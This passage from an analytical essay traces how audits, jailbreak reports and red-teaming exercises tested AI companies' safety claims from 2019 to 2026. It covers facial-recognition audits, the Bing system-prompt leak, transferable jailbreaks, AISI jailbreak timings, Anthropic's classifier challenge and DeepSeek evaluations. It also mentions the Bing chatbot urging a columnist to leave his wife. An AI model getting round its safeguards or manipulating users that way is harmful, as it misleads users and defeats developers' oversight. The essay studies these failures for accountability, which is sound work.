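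Amazon's advice could protect people only if the police followed it, and Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* reported that some did not. Buolamwini added that software can assign high confidence to a wrong match, and that some customers were still using older versions. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, used Rekognition to search about 350,000 police photographs. It told O'Brien that bias in the software did not affect the office's actions because a person made the final decision. That is only partly reassuring, because an officer can reject a bad match but the software still determines which faces the officer looks at.

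### The pauses in police sales, June 2020

In 2019, Buolamwini asked Congress to stop police from adopting face recognition until there were rules for it. San Francisco had banned its own agencies from using it a week before she testified. The big companies kept offering it for another year, and then three of them changed their policies within four days.

IBM (2020) told members of Congress in a letter on 8 June that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. It offered to work with them on racial equality through police reform, responsible use of technology, and education and skills. The letter cited the deaths of George Floyd, whom a Minneapolis police officer had killed two weeks earlier, and other Black Americans as a reminder that the fight against racism was still urgent. It also called for sellers and users of AI to test it for bias and have those tests audited. Two days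 later, Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of its facial recognition in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. The company said that Congress seemed ready to regulate and might need the time, but did not mention the face-recognition audits. On 11 June, Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to American police until there was a national law.

The audits had given critics figures to cite, but Amazon had kept selling Rekognition for more than a year after learning of the audit that covered it. The protests over Floyd's death explain the timing of its halt to police use much better. Amazon had also been under pressure from its employees, the ACLU and shareholders. ACLU (2020) described its own two-year campaign, and Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* notes that shareholders had voted on proposals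 about the product on 27 May.

The pauses also cost the companies little. *Microsoft joins Amazon, IBM in pausing face scans for police* (O'Brien, 2020) reports that Microsoft was not selling face-recognition software to any American police department at the time, and less famous companies such as NEC and Idemia dominated the market. According to *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* (Pisani, 2020), Clare Garvie of Georgetown University had found only two US agencies that had used or tested Rekognition, and one of them had decided against it.

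In May 2021, Amazon extended its pause on police use of its facial-recognition software until further notice, Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021) reported. The pause was narrower than the announcement had suggested. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* found from archived terms of service that, from 26 June 2020, the pause covered only comparing faces in criminal investigations. In 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition. Amazon replied that the product has many other features and that nothing in the disclosure showed a breach.

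The audits' clearest effect was therefore on the products. Three companies corrected a measurable fault within about six months of learning about it, much as software vendors patched flaws faster when the flaws were publicized. There is much weaker evidence that the audits changed who could buy the products.

### ChatGPT and its first users

Repeating the Gender Shades audit required someone to collect and label more than a thousand photographs. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, anyone with a free account could test a safety claim by typing a prompt, and post a screenshot of the result a minute later.

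OpenAI presented ChatGPT's release as a step towards "increasingly safe and useful AI systems", which is a comparative claim. It had tried to make the model refuse inappropriate requests, and it used a separate filter to warn about or block some unsafe content. But it warned that ChatGPT would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions" and that the filter would miss some unsafe content and flag some safe content. Some of the press repeated the warning, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* quoted it at length.

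Users were sharing jailbreaks within a day or so. By February 2023 some were posting numbered versions of a popular one, releasing a new version when the last stopped working. Contributors to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, tried to get bigoted material from ChatGPT and found it "not very difficult". They thought OpenAI had made its standards stricter since its earlier models but could not enforce them against a clever user.

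OpenAI had admitted that such failures would happen, so the published jailbreaks did not refute what it had written. They did show how little effort a failure took, which the phrase "sometimes respond to harmful instructions" leaves open. A reader could take "sometimes" to mean one request in a thousand, or any request from someone willing to spend ten minutes on it.

People who followed AI closely disagreed about what the jailbreaks showed about OpenAI. Some concluded that the company had tried hard but lacked testers as inventive as the whole internet. Others thought it had known that users would break the model and had seen their attempts as a useful way to learn. In the terms used for Volkswagen and Diebold, the first group doubted OpenAI's competence. The second had less reason to doubt its honesty, because the announcement included a warning, but could still ask whether it should have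 released a product it knew to be so easy to misuse. The release note fits the second view better. Specialists also had a precedent, since Redwood Research had recently trained a story-writing model to avoid violence and had never managed to stop determined people from getting round the training.

### Bing Chat's hidden instructions

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine. The chatbot was built on a newer OpenAI model, and Microsoft said the two companies had put safeguards in place against harmful content. Within about a day, Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, got it to reveal the instructions Microsoft had written to govern its behaviour. They included the chatbot's internal code name, Sydney, and a rule against disclosing that name. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, separately obtained much the same text.

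At first readers could not know whether the instructions were real, because chatbots often make things up. Two people got nearly the same text, which made it less likely that the chatbot had invented it. Microsoft then confirmed to journalists that the instructions were genuine and said it kept adjusting them. The confirmation took days, whereas the makers of locks and pacemakers had argued for months or years about whether a demonstration was fair.

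The leaked instructions were mostly harmless. The leak mattered mainly because it showed that telling a model in writing to keep something secret does not ensure that it will. This was useful information for customers who planned to put confidential text into a similar product.

A different exposure made Microsoft change the product. On 16 February *The New York Times* published a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot told the columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. The next day Microsoft limited users to five questions in a conversation and 50 a day, explaining that very long conversations could confuse the model. It began to relax the limits within a week.

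Investors seemed to care more about whether a chatbot worked well. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by almost 8% on 8 February after journalists noticed a factual error in an advertisement for its chatbot, Bard. The average fall for software flaws in Telang and Wattal's study was 0.6%. But one day's share price movement cannot show how much of Alphabet's fall was due to the error and how much to the news that Microsoft had just launched a rival to Google's main business.

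### Claims about GPT-4, and what a bug bounty left out

OpenAI made a more precise comparison when it released its next model, GPT-4, in March 2023. In its internal tests, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than the previous model to respond to requests for forbidden content. OpenAI also said that jailbreaks still existed. The security researcher Alex Polyakov found one in a few hours, which was consistent with both statements. Outsiders could not check the 82% figure because they did not have OpenAI's test set.

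In April OpenAI started a bug bounty that paid up to $20,000 for ordinary security flaws, such as a way into somebody else's account. It excluded jailbreaks because, the company said, problems with a model's behaviour are not separate bugs that can be fixed one at a time. In the software of the 1990s, patching a programming mistake removed it, but a developer who trains a model to resist one jailbreak may leave many similar ones working. The exclusion meant that people who found jailbreaks could not earn money by reporting them privately, though they could still get attention by publishing them.

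The strongest action by any regulator that spring had little to do with jailbreaks. At the end of March, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, citing a leak of users' conversations and payment details, the lack of a legal basis for collecting personal data to train the model, and the absence of age checks. ChatGPT returned to Italy about four weeks later, after OpenAI made changes. The authority had a personal-data law to enforce, but no comparable law set a standard for how hard a chatbot must be to misuse.

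### Attacks that carried over between models

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, by Andy Zou and co-authors, described a way to find jailbreaks by computer search in the summer of 2023. The researchers ran the search on models whose inner workings anyone could download, and many of the jailbreaks it found also worked on commercial chatbots whose workings were secret. This made it harder for companies to regard jailbreaks as tricks that ingenious individuals found one at a time.

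Under these attacks, GPT-3.5 answered more than 80% of the harmful requests, Google's PaLM 2 about two-thirds, GPT-4 nearly half, and Anthropic's Claude 2 only about 2%. A request counted as answered if any one of several attempts succeeded, which raises the rates somewhat but is reasonable because a real attacker can also try several times.

The transfer between models was the most important result for anyone deciding whether to trust a developer. Jailbreaking one chatbot by hand shows a weakness in that chatbot, but when an attack developed on one company's model works on another's, it suggests that the models share a weakness. That gives customers some reason to lower their confidence in products nobody has attacked yet. Such a spillover of distrust would have been partly justified here, unlike the one that affected BMW after the Volkswagen scandal, though the attack's 2% success rate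 on Claude 2 shows that it would not have been equally justified for every company.

Zou and his co-authors told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their results before releasing the paper and its code. They defended the release by arguing that the techniques were simple, resembled published ones, and would have occurred to any determined team. Hobbs had made a similar argument about burglars. The paper's references support the point about earlier work, since they include papers on universal attacks against image and speech recognition and on attacks that transfer between systems.

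The companies blocked the examples in the paper and said they were working on making their models more resistant. The weakness remained, since the same search could produce more examples, and Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, told *Wired* that his team had thousands. Culp's 2001 complaint about published exploits applied more strongly here than it had to Microsoft, because in 2023 there was no patch to install. But jailbreaking a chatbot in 2023 mostly produced offensive text and information available elsewhere, so it did far less damage than Code Red.

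### The White House commitments and the event at DEF CON

On 21 July 2023, six days before that paper came out, the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to have their models tested before release, partly by independent experts, and to make it easier for outsiders to report flaws afterwards. The full text mentioned bounties, contests or prizes for reporting unsafe behaviour, the kind of report that OpenAI's bug bounty had excluded in April.

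The announcement gave the risks of AI in areas such as biology and cybersecurity as the reason for testing. It did not attribute the commitments to the jailbreaks of ChatGPT or to Bing's leaked instructions, and any claim that these caused the commitments would be a guess. The companies also promised to publish reports on their models' capabilities and limits, but the commitments did not give outside testers the right to publish.

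The administration was more directly involved in a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON conference that August. It had announced in May that leading developers would let visitors attack their models there. The conference's AI Village ran the event with the non-profits Humane Intelligence and SeedAI. Eight companies supplied models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

The organisers counted 2,244 participants, who held more than 17,000 conversations with the models. Each participant had 50 minutes and chose from 21 tasks, such as getting a model to state false information or reveal a number it was supposed to keep secret. One student got a model to agree that nine plus ten is 21. The judges accepted roughly 2,700 of the attempts, or about 15%, as successful. That figure is hard to interpret as a measure of safety. It is probably too high for ordinary users, who are not trying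 to make a model fail, while a skilled attacker with a week would do much better than the participants did.

Critics called the event a publicity exercise. The companies had volunteered, and whatever the hackers found, they could tell the public that thousands of hackers had tested their models at the White House's request. The organisers did not publish their full report until 2024, after several of the companies had released newer models. Supporters could answer that the event included people companies rarely hire as testers, such as community-college students, and that participants looked for everyday failures such as bias and false information as well as dramatic ones.

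The critics' strongest point is that the public could learn little about each company. Participants did not know whose model they were attacking, and the published results did not identify the models. A customer could learn from the report that chatbots in general were easy to mislead, but not which company's chatbot to avoid. Anonymity probably made it easier to persuade eight competitors to take part, but it also removed the pressure that Raji and Buolamwini thought had worked on Microsoft, IBM and Megvii.

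## Jailbreaks become measurements, 2024 to spring 2026

The DEF CON success rate of about 15% combined attempts by more than two thousand visitors on eight companies' models. Over the next two years, government testers, security firms and developers published more informative figures, such as how often a particular attack worked on a named model and how long an expert needed to jailbreak it.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, produced one of the early sets of jailbreak measurements. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, published in May 2024, concluded that every model it had tested was "highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks". The researchers first asked the models harmful questions directly. They then built one fairly simple attack for each model, tuned it on a small set of questions and tested it on a different set, so that a high score would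 mean the attack worked generally.

The institute reported results for four models, identified only by colour. Without an attack, most of them rarely complied, although one answered up to 28% of the harmful questions in the institute's private set. Under attack, all four answered almost every question at least once in five attempts. Counting the best of five raises the score considerably. A model that complied on 40% of single attempts would comply at least once in five about 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵), if the attempts were independent. This is a fair way to count because an attacker can also try five times, but readers cannot compare the result with a single-attempt rate.

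The researchers also tested whether jailbroken models still gave correct answers, which screenshots of jailbreaks had usually left unclear. They asked the models harmless questions on similar subjects, with and without the attack, and found no substantial drop in accuracy.

AISI sent the details to the developers and told the public that its work gave no assurance that any model was "safe" or "unsafe". Customers could not tell which model to avoid. But if simple attacks worked on all the models, no developer could plausibly suggest that its own resisted jailbreaks in general. A developer could still claim that a new model was harder to jailbreak than the last one, or that a search of a stated length had found no universal jailbreak.

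### Anthropic's public challenge

Anthropic made both of these claims on 3 February 2025, when it published its research on classifiers. In the search of more than 3,000 hours described earlier, 183 people had two months to find one technique that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. The company offered up to $15,000, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype they attacked was impractical because it refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

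The company tested an improved version only with an automated evaluation. Of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86% succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in the sample of 5,000 conversations, and increased computation by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues conceded that the classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak, but believed that the remaining ones would take far more effort to find.

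People had searched the impractical version for jailbreaks, but only automated tests had covered the practical one. A week-long public demonstration helped fill this gap. Anyone could try to get the guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, and an automatic grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards. Anthropic offered no prize at first, but on the third day it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. VentureBeat reported on the opening day that a fault in the interface had let some people advance without jailbreaking the model.

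Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 exchanges with the model and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. The company judged that one of them, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had found a universal jailbreak and that another had a borderline case. It judged that the other two had not met its criteria. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

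Before the challenge, Anthropic wrote that its classifiers filtered "the overwhelming majority" of jailbreaks. Afterwards, it wrote that they could help reduce the risks, especially when combined with other methods. The result was consistent with both statements, but the second is a much weaker claim.

Anthropic pointed out two ways in which the challenge had been easier than a real attack. The grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to find out in a laboratory. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in a real product it could have blocked techniques as it noticed them. Both points are reasonable, but a real attacker has more than a week and may not need one technique that answers everything. The programmer Simon Willison had been disappointed that the earlier search counted only universal jailbreaks, because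 a technique that worked on some of the questions would also have shown worrying gaps. Anthropic's chart of the public challenge shows all 339 participants passing the first level, though that question was about safety precautions.

### Whether inviting attack made the claim more credible

Schneier argued in 1998 that contests of this kind are a terrible way to demonstrate security. A company sets arbitrary rules, offers a prize, and treats the lack of a winner as proof. He questioned whether ten people who each spend 100 hours on a problem have done 1,000 hours of analysis, since they may all have tried the same things and may not be skilled. He also thought the prizes were too small to attract the best people. At $125 an hour, the rate he assumed for a competent codebreaker, a $10,000 prize would cover two weeks' work, and only the first person to succeed would receive it.

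These objections apply to Anthropic's totals. The 3,700 hours come to about 11 hours per participant, and the $55,000 to about $15 an hour. A professional who could sell a working technique elsewhere had little reason to enter. Anthropic also decided which successes were universal, and outsiders had to accept its judgement about the two it rejected.

Schneier was mainly objecting, however, to the inference that a product is secure because nobody has broken it, and people did break this one. Their success showed that the improved system could be broken and roughly how much effort that took. The challenge also gave readers some reason to trust Anthropic's honesty, since the company published an unfavorable result, named the winners and paid two people it owed nothing under the announced rules. Bramah & Co., by contrast, had paid Hobbs under protest and then disparaged its own padlock. The challenge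 gave readers less reason to trust Anthropic's competence, because most had no figure for a rival's system under the same conditions.

Anthropic described a new version of the classifiers in January 2026 and wrote that no AI system on the market had perfectly robust defences. Its testers had spent more than 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts. They had found one high-risk vulnerability, or 0.005 per thousand attempts, and no universal jailbreak "yet". This is a carefully bounded claim, but the absence of a universal jailbreak is weak evidence of progress. Suppose the new system were no better than the one in the public challenge, and that universal jailbreaks turned up at the rate seen there, one per 3,700 hours. Testers would then expect 1,700 / 3,700 ≈ 0.46 of them in 1,700 hours, and the chance of finding none would be

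e^(−0.46) ≈ 0.63

or 63%. The calculation assumes equally skilled testers, who may in fact have been better the second time. A direct comparison is more persuasive. When Anthropic replaced separate checks on requests and answers with one classifier that examined both together, successful attacks by human testers fell by more than half. The finished system also added only about 1% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of harmless requests, so the company could afford to use it.

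### DeepSeek and its American comparison models

The Chinese start-up DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Researchers from the network company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested it independently and reported on 31 January that an automated attack had worked on all 50 harmful prompts they tried, a "100% attack success rate" (Fortune, 2025). The attack succeeded on 26% of the same prompts against OpenAI's o1-preview and 36% against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*.

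Cisco had drawn the 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests in seven categories. All 50 succeeded against R1, which means the true rate is very probably above 94%, so R1 was clearly much weaker than the two American models. The gap between those two is five prompts and may be chance. The categories differ greatly in seriousness, and SecurityWeek lists copyright violations and misinformation alongside chemical weapons, so a rate of 100% does not measure how much danger the model added. Cisco also had a commercial interest in the subject, having bought an AI security firm the year before.

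Futurism noted that Llama 3.1, a model from the American company Meta, failed on 96% of the prompts. That was two fewer prompts than R1, yet many headlines presented the result as a fact about a Chinese company. Anyone could download R1 or Llama, while the two models that did much better ran only on their developers' or partners' computers.

The US government ran a larger comparison that September through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing body at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, by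 planting malicious instructions in the material they worked on. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on leading American models.

The announcement was plainly political. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", and the administration had instructed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. The politics are a reason to look closely at the method, though the figures agree with what Cisco had found eight months before. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran downloaded copies of the models instead of using the companies' own services. This cannot be true of all the American models, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not let anyone download GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. CAISI therefore seems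 to have compared DeepSeek's models on their own partly with American models protected by their developers' systems. That comparison is the relevant one for a business that plans to download DeepSeek's model, but it is weak evidence about the safeguards on DeepSeek's own website.

A later test suggests that those were weak too. In *Security Stress Test*, Kellin Pelrine found that attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every domain tested, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. A jailbreak already published for the previous model still worked unchanged on DeepSeek's paid service. DeepSeek could have blocked it at least there, much as a software vendor in the 1990s could have patched a flaw published on Bugtraq.

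Chinese models need not have poor safeguards, however. In mid-2026 CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than the other downloadable Chinese models it had evaluated. GLM-5.2 still blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American reference models did.

### Why governments blocked DeepSeek

Several governments restricted DeepSeek within weeks of the Cisco report, but officials cited privacy and security concerns rather than jailbreaks. Australia removed the chatbot from government devices on the advice of its security agencies, citing privacy and the risk of malware (Taipei Times, 2025). South Korean ministry sources were worried about how the company collected users' data, Lim (2025) reported in *South Korea's government is the latest to block China's DeepSeek*. The country's data-protection regulator later paused new downloads until DeepSeek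 complied with its privacy law. Taiwan cited security concerns when it banned the model from government agencies (Euronews, 2025).

Italy banned DeepSeek's chatbot nationwide over privacy, and GZERO Media reports that New York, North Carolina, Texas and Virginia kept it off state-owned devices. DeepSeek said in its own policy that it stored data in China. In RMIT's *DeepSeek blocked on government devices*, the technology researcher Dana Mckay explained that the Chinese government can obtain such data for economic or social reasons as well as in criminal investigations.

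These concerns and the jailbreak results point to different remedies. An office that runs the model on its own computers need not send its data to China, but the model is still easy to misuse. The data problem with using DeepSeek's website would have existed even if nobody had ever jailbroken the model. Regulators acted where they had a privacy law or a security rule to apply, as Italy did in its 2023 order against ChatGPT.

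Developers also kept downloading DeepSeek's models. According to NIST, downloads from model-sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. Most of that growth must have come after the first jailbreak reports. Some developers may not have heard of the reports, some may have added their own safeguards, and some probably wanted a cheap model that seldom refused.

### Ten minutes, seven hours and a 100% success rate

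A success rate measured with a fixed set of attacks goes out of date once developers learn to block those attacks. The AI Security Institute (AISI) also measured how long its experts needed to find a new universal jailbreak. By the end of 2025, its team had found one in every system it tested. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives some of the times. The table adds figures from Davies's talk and the result for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026.

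| System | Kind of misuse | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model | Biological | 10 minutes |
| A leading model released six months later | Biological | More than 7 hours |
| A well-defended model | Biological | About 5 hours |
| The same well-defended model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |

Computer Weekly and BABL AI both reported the trends report's figures correctly but drew opposite conclusions. Computer Weekly called the rise from minutes to hours "a significant improvement". BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* noted that AISI had jailbroken every model.

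Suppose, as a simple model, that attackers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, taking an average of 10 minutes for the older system and seven hours for the newer one. Of attackers who try for up to an hour, more than 99% would succeed against the older system and about 13% against the newer one. Of those who try for up to 40 hours, more than 99% would succeed against either. This should encourage an official worried about impulsive amateurs, but not one worried about a hostile state. AISI's staff resemble the persistent attackers, since breaking models is their job. They have never failed, so another success gives almost no information about a new model, and an observer should look at how long it took instead.

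The time taken to find a jailbreak is also an imperfect measure, because it reflects how long the first person needed, and anyone who copies the technique afterwards may need only minutes. The 10-minute result came from an attack that was already public, whereas the seven-hour one required a new attack. If somebody published that new attack, others might also be able to jailbreak the newer system in minutes until its developer blocked the attack. A developer can never block an attack on a model that people have downloaded. AISI adds that it measures whether a model complied, not whether a novice could use the answer.

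The 40-fold increase also comes from comparing two systems that AISI did not name, so readers cannot tell whether the same company made both. Davies said that the latest models from different providers took his team between 30 minutes and five hours to jailbreak. Part of the increase could therefore reflect a difference between companies instead of six months of progress. AISI attributes the differences to how much money and effort developers spend on safeguards, and that explanation seems well supported. In data from a public attack competition, a model's general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack, so customers can't assume that the most capable model is also the hardest to misuse.

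It is also unclear how much a successful jailbreak helps an attacker. AISI's techniques produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. But in further tests of its first classifiers, Anthropic found that some jailbreaks cut the model's score on a set of advanced science questions from 74% to as little as 32%, so an attacker using them would often have received wrong answers. Anthropic was not much reassured, because the loss varied between techniques and a better one might avoid it.

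### GPT-5 and GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and within days two security firms, NeuralTrust and SPLX, announced that they had got past its safeguards. NeuralTrust reported getting the model to give instructions for making a petrol bomb. Both firms sell protection for AI systems, so they benefited from publicity about a famous new model. Their results were still informative for any business that had assumed the newest model was safe for its customers to use without further protection.

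The announcements were consistent with Davies's finding that protection varied by kind of misuse. AISI had worked with OpenAI to find and fix attacks on GPT-5, but companies concentrate such work on the worst dangers, above all biological weapons, and a recipe for a petrol bomb falls outside that area. Seven weeks later, GPT-5 was one of the four American models that had a combined rate of 8% in CAISI's comparison. The two findings are compatible, because an attack designed for one model can succeed within a day even if a common technique rarely works on that model.

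OpenAI published an unfavourable result about its own model, GPT-5.5. In the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was releasing the model with its "strongest set of safeguards to date". It also reported that AISI had found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. The attack took six hours of expert work to develop. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but AISI could not check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration error.

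The system card also says that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from a separate set of tests by outside experts. That result does not cover AISI's attack, though a hurried reader could think it does. OpenAI had grounds for saying that it had responded to AISI's finding, but at release nobody outside the company had confirmed that the response was enough.

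The comparative claim is also hard to check because "strongest set of safeguards" describes the complete system, for which the card gives no comparable score. OpenAI measured how often the model itself followed company policy on difficult cybersecurity requests taken from real use. GPT-5.5 did so 92.8% of the time and its predecessor 96.4%, so GPT-5.5's error rate was twice as high, at 7.2% compared with 3.6%. On artificial requests the two were almost level. Some of the errors may have been needless refusals, because the sets included harmless requests as well as forbidden ones. OpenAI had also added new monitoring around the model, so the complete system could have been stronger even if the model was slightly worse.

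The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* said that the jailbreak took "just six hours" and treated it as further proof of a serious weakness. AISI had needed seven hours to jailbreak one model's biological safeguards, but the shorter time does not mean that safeguards had got worse, because AISI usually finds jailbreaks more easily outside biology. Six hours for cyberattacks may be a good result by the standards of 2025.

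The capability results in the same article are a better reason for concern. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of AISI's expert-level cybersecurity tasks, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4, and in two of ten attempts it completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulation had no defenders, so the attack might have failed on a real network. Still, an attacker would have gained more from six hours spent jailbreaking GPT-5.5 than from six hours spent on an older model. If safeguards don't become harder to break as models become more capable, the risk grows even when the published time to jailbreak stays the same. Developers have started to search for jailbreaks on a larger scale, and OpenAI reported using more than 700,000 hours of computing time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6.

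### Harmful answers that needed no jailbreak

In March 2026, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published tests of ten popular chatbots in which testers posed as teenagers interested in violence. Most of the chatbots gave some help with planning an attack, and the testers mostly just asked for it.

AISI had seen the same problem on a smaller scale. One of the anonymous models it tested in 2024 answered up to 28% of the private harmful questions without an attack, and AISI noted in its trends report that models answered some malicious requests directly even in categories with strong safeguards. The hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak are irrelevant to those requests, which succeed without one.

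A developer can respond to a jailbreak by saying that the attack took rare skill, that it has since blocked the technique, or that it never promised perfect resistance. These replies work poorly when a chatbot answers a plain question from someone who has announced a violent purpose. Such a failure also casts doubt on a more basic claim. Anthropic and OpenAI had both acknowledged that experts would get past their safeguards, so an expert's success did not contradict their claims. But when a company says it trains its model to refuse harmful requests, customers can at least take this to mean that the model usually refuses when nobody is trying to trick it.

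It is easier to dispute what counts as a failure in these tests than in jailbreak tests. OpenAI supplied the malicious requests that AISI used on GPT-5.5, so there was no argument about whether the model should have refused them. But a question about a school's address or a rifle's range is ordinary in most conversations, and alarming only because of what the user said earlier. Testers and developers can disagree about when a chatbot should make that connection, and a chatbot that makes it too readily will refuse hunters and worried parents. The testers' choice of questions therefore affects the result more than it does in a jailbreak test, and a single percentage for "harmful answers" may include some that most people would have given themselves.

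Parents, schools and consumer regulators should still give more weight to failures that happen without a jailbreak, since these affect users who have no special skill and may be in distress. Officials responsible for preventing biological or computer attacks have more reason to worry about a universal jailbreak that takes six hours, because attackers can spend that long on it.

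## The suspension of Claude Fable 5, June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an order that took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a leading American model, off the market because somebody had got round its safeguards. The model had been public for three days, and it stayed offline until 1 July. Amrith Ramkumar, who covered the dispute for *The Wall Street Journal*, told Sy and Hudgins of PBS News Hour that the order was the first of its kind he knew of. Governments had earlier restricted ChatGPT and DeepSeek over personal data and security, not over jailbreaks.

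### Mythos and the quarrels before the release

Fable 5 belongs to Anthropic's Mythos class of models, which can find unknown flaws in software and combine several of them into a working attack. Anthropic at first considered Mythos too dangerous to release to the public. In April it gave a preview to 12 American technology and finance companies, including Amazon, so that they could repair their own software before attackers had anything similar. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then added about 40 more companies in consultation with US security agencies.

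The government also tried the model on its own networks. On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA declined to comment, according to SecurityWeek. Capacity reported that a source had told the Associated Press that Mythos found certain vulnerabilities within hours but could not necessarily exploit them in that time. Warner's account probably overstates what happened. Even the milder account would alarm those responsible for the networks, although the NSA continued to use Mythos on them (The Next Web, 2026).

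Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models because it would not drop contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before given an American company, and Anthropic went to court. In the spring the two sides also argued over who could use Mythos. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when asked. Even so, the White House threatened Anthropic with export controls, according to Axios' *They screwed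 us* (2026). *The Washington Post* reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says that he had dropped a plan for a 90-day government review of new models after industry leaders objected. The final order cut the period to 30 days and ruled out any compulsory licence or approval. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence.

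### The release and the first public claim

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to vetted partners. When Fable's classifiers flagged a request about a sensitive subject such as cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) repeats the company's main claim, that tests had shown the safeguards to be "substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model". The tests consisted of thousands of hours of red-teaming by Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private organisations. Anthropic also kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, a policy that customers disliked. It had said at launch that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

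Press reports simplified this. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described safeguards that "prevent everyday coders from using the model to hack infrastructure". It also noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. A reader could reasonably wonder how much the safeguards had improved in that time.

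Shortly after the release, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker known for jailbreaks, announced on X that Fable 5 had been "liberated" and posted screenshots of answers on sensitive subjects, along with what were supposedly the model's internal instructions. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a company spokesperson denied this was a real jailbreak. The spokesperson said that Pliny had overcome the model's own refusals, but that the classifiers, which run separately, were still working. Anthropic added that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general, publicly available information.

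Outsiders could not check this, since only Anthropic could look up which model had produced which answer. It is at least plausible, because Fable's system hands sensitive requests to Opus 4.8, and a user reading the weaker model's reply might think he had jailbroken the stronger one. But Anthropic was using a narrow definition, under which a true jailbreak has to give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Most people would call it a jailbreak whenever a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. By the end of the month, Anthropic itself was calling the reported bypasses "minor" jailbreaks.

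### From a phone call to a shutdown

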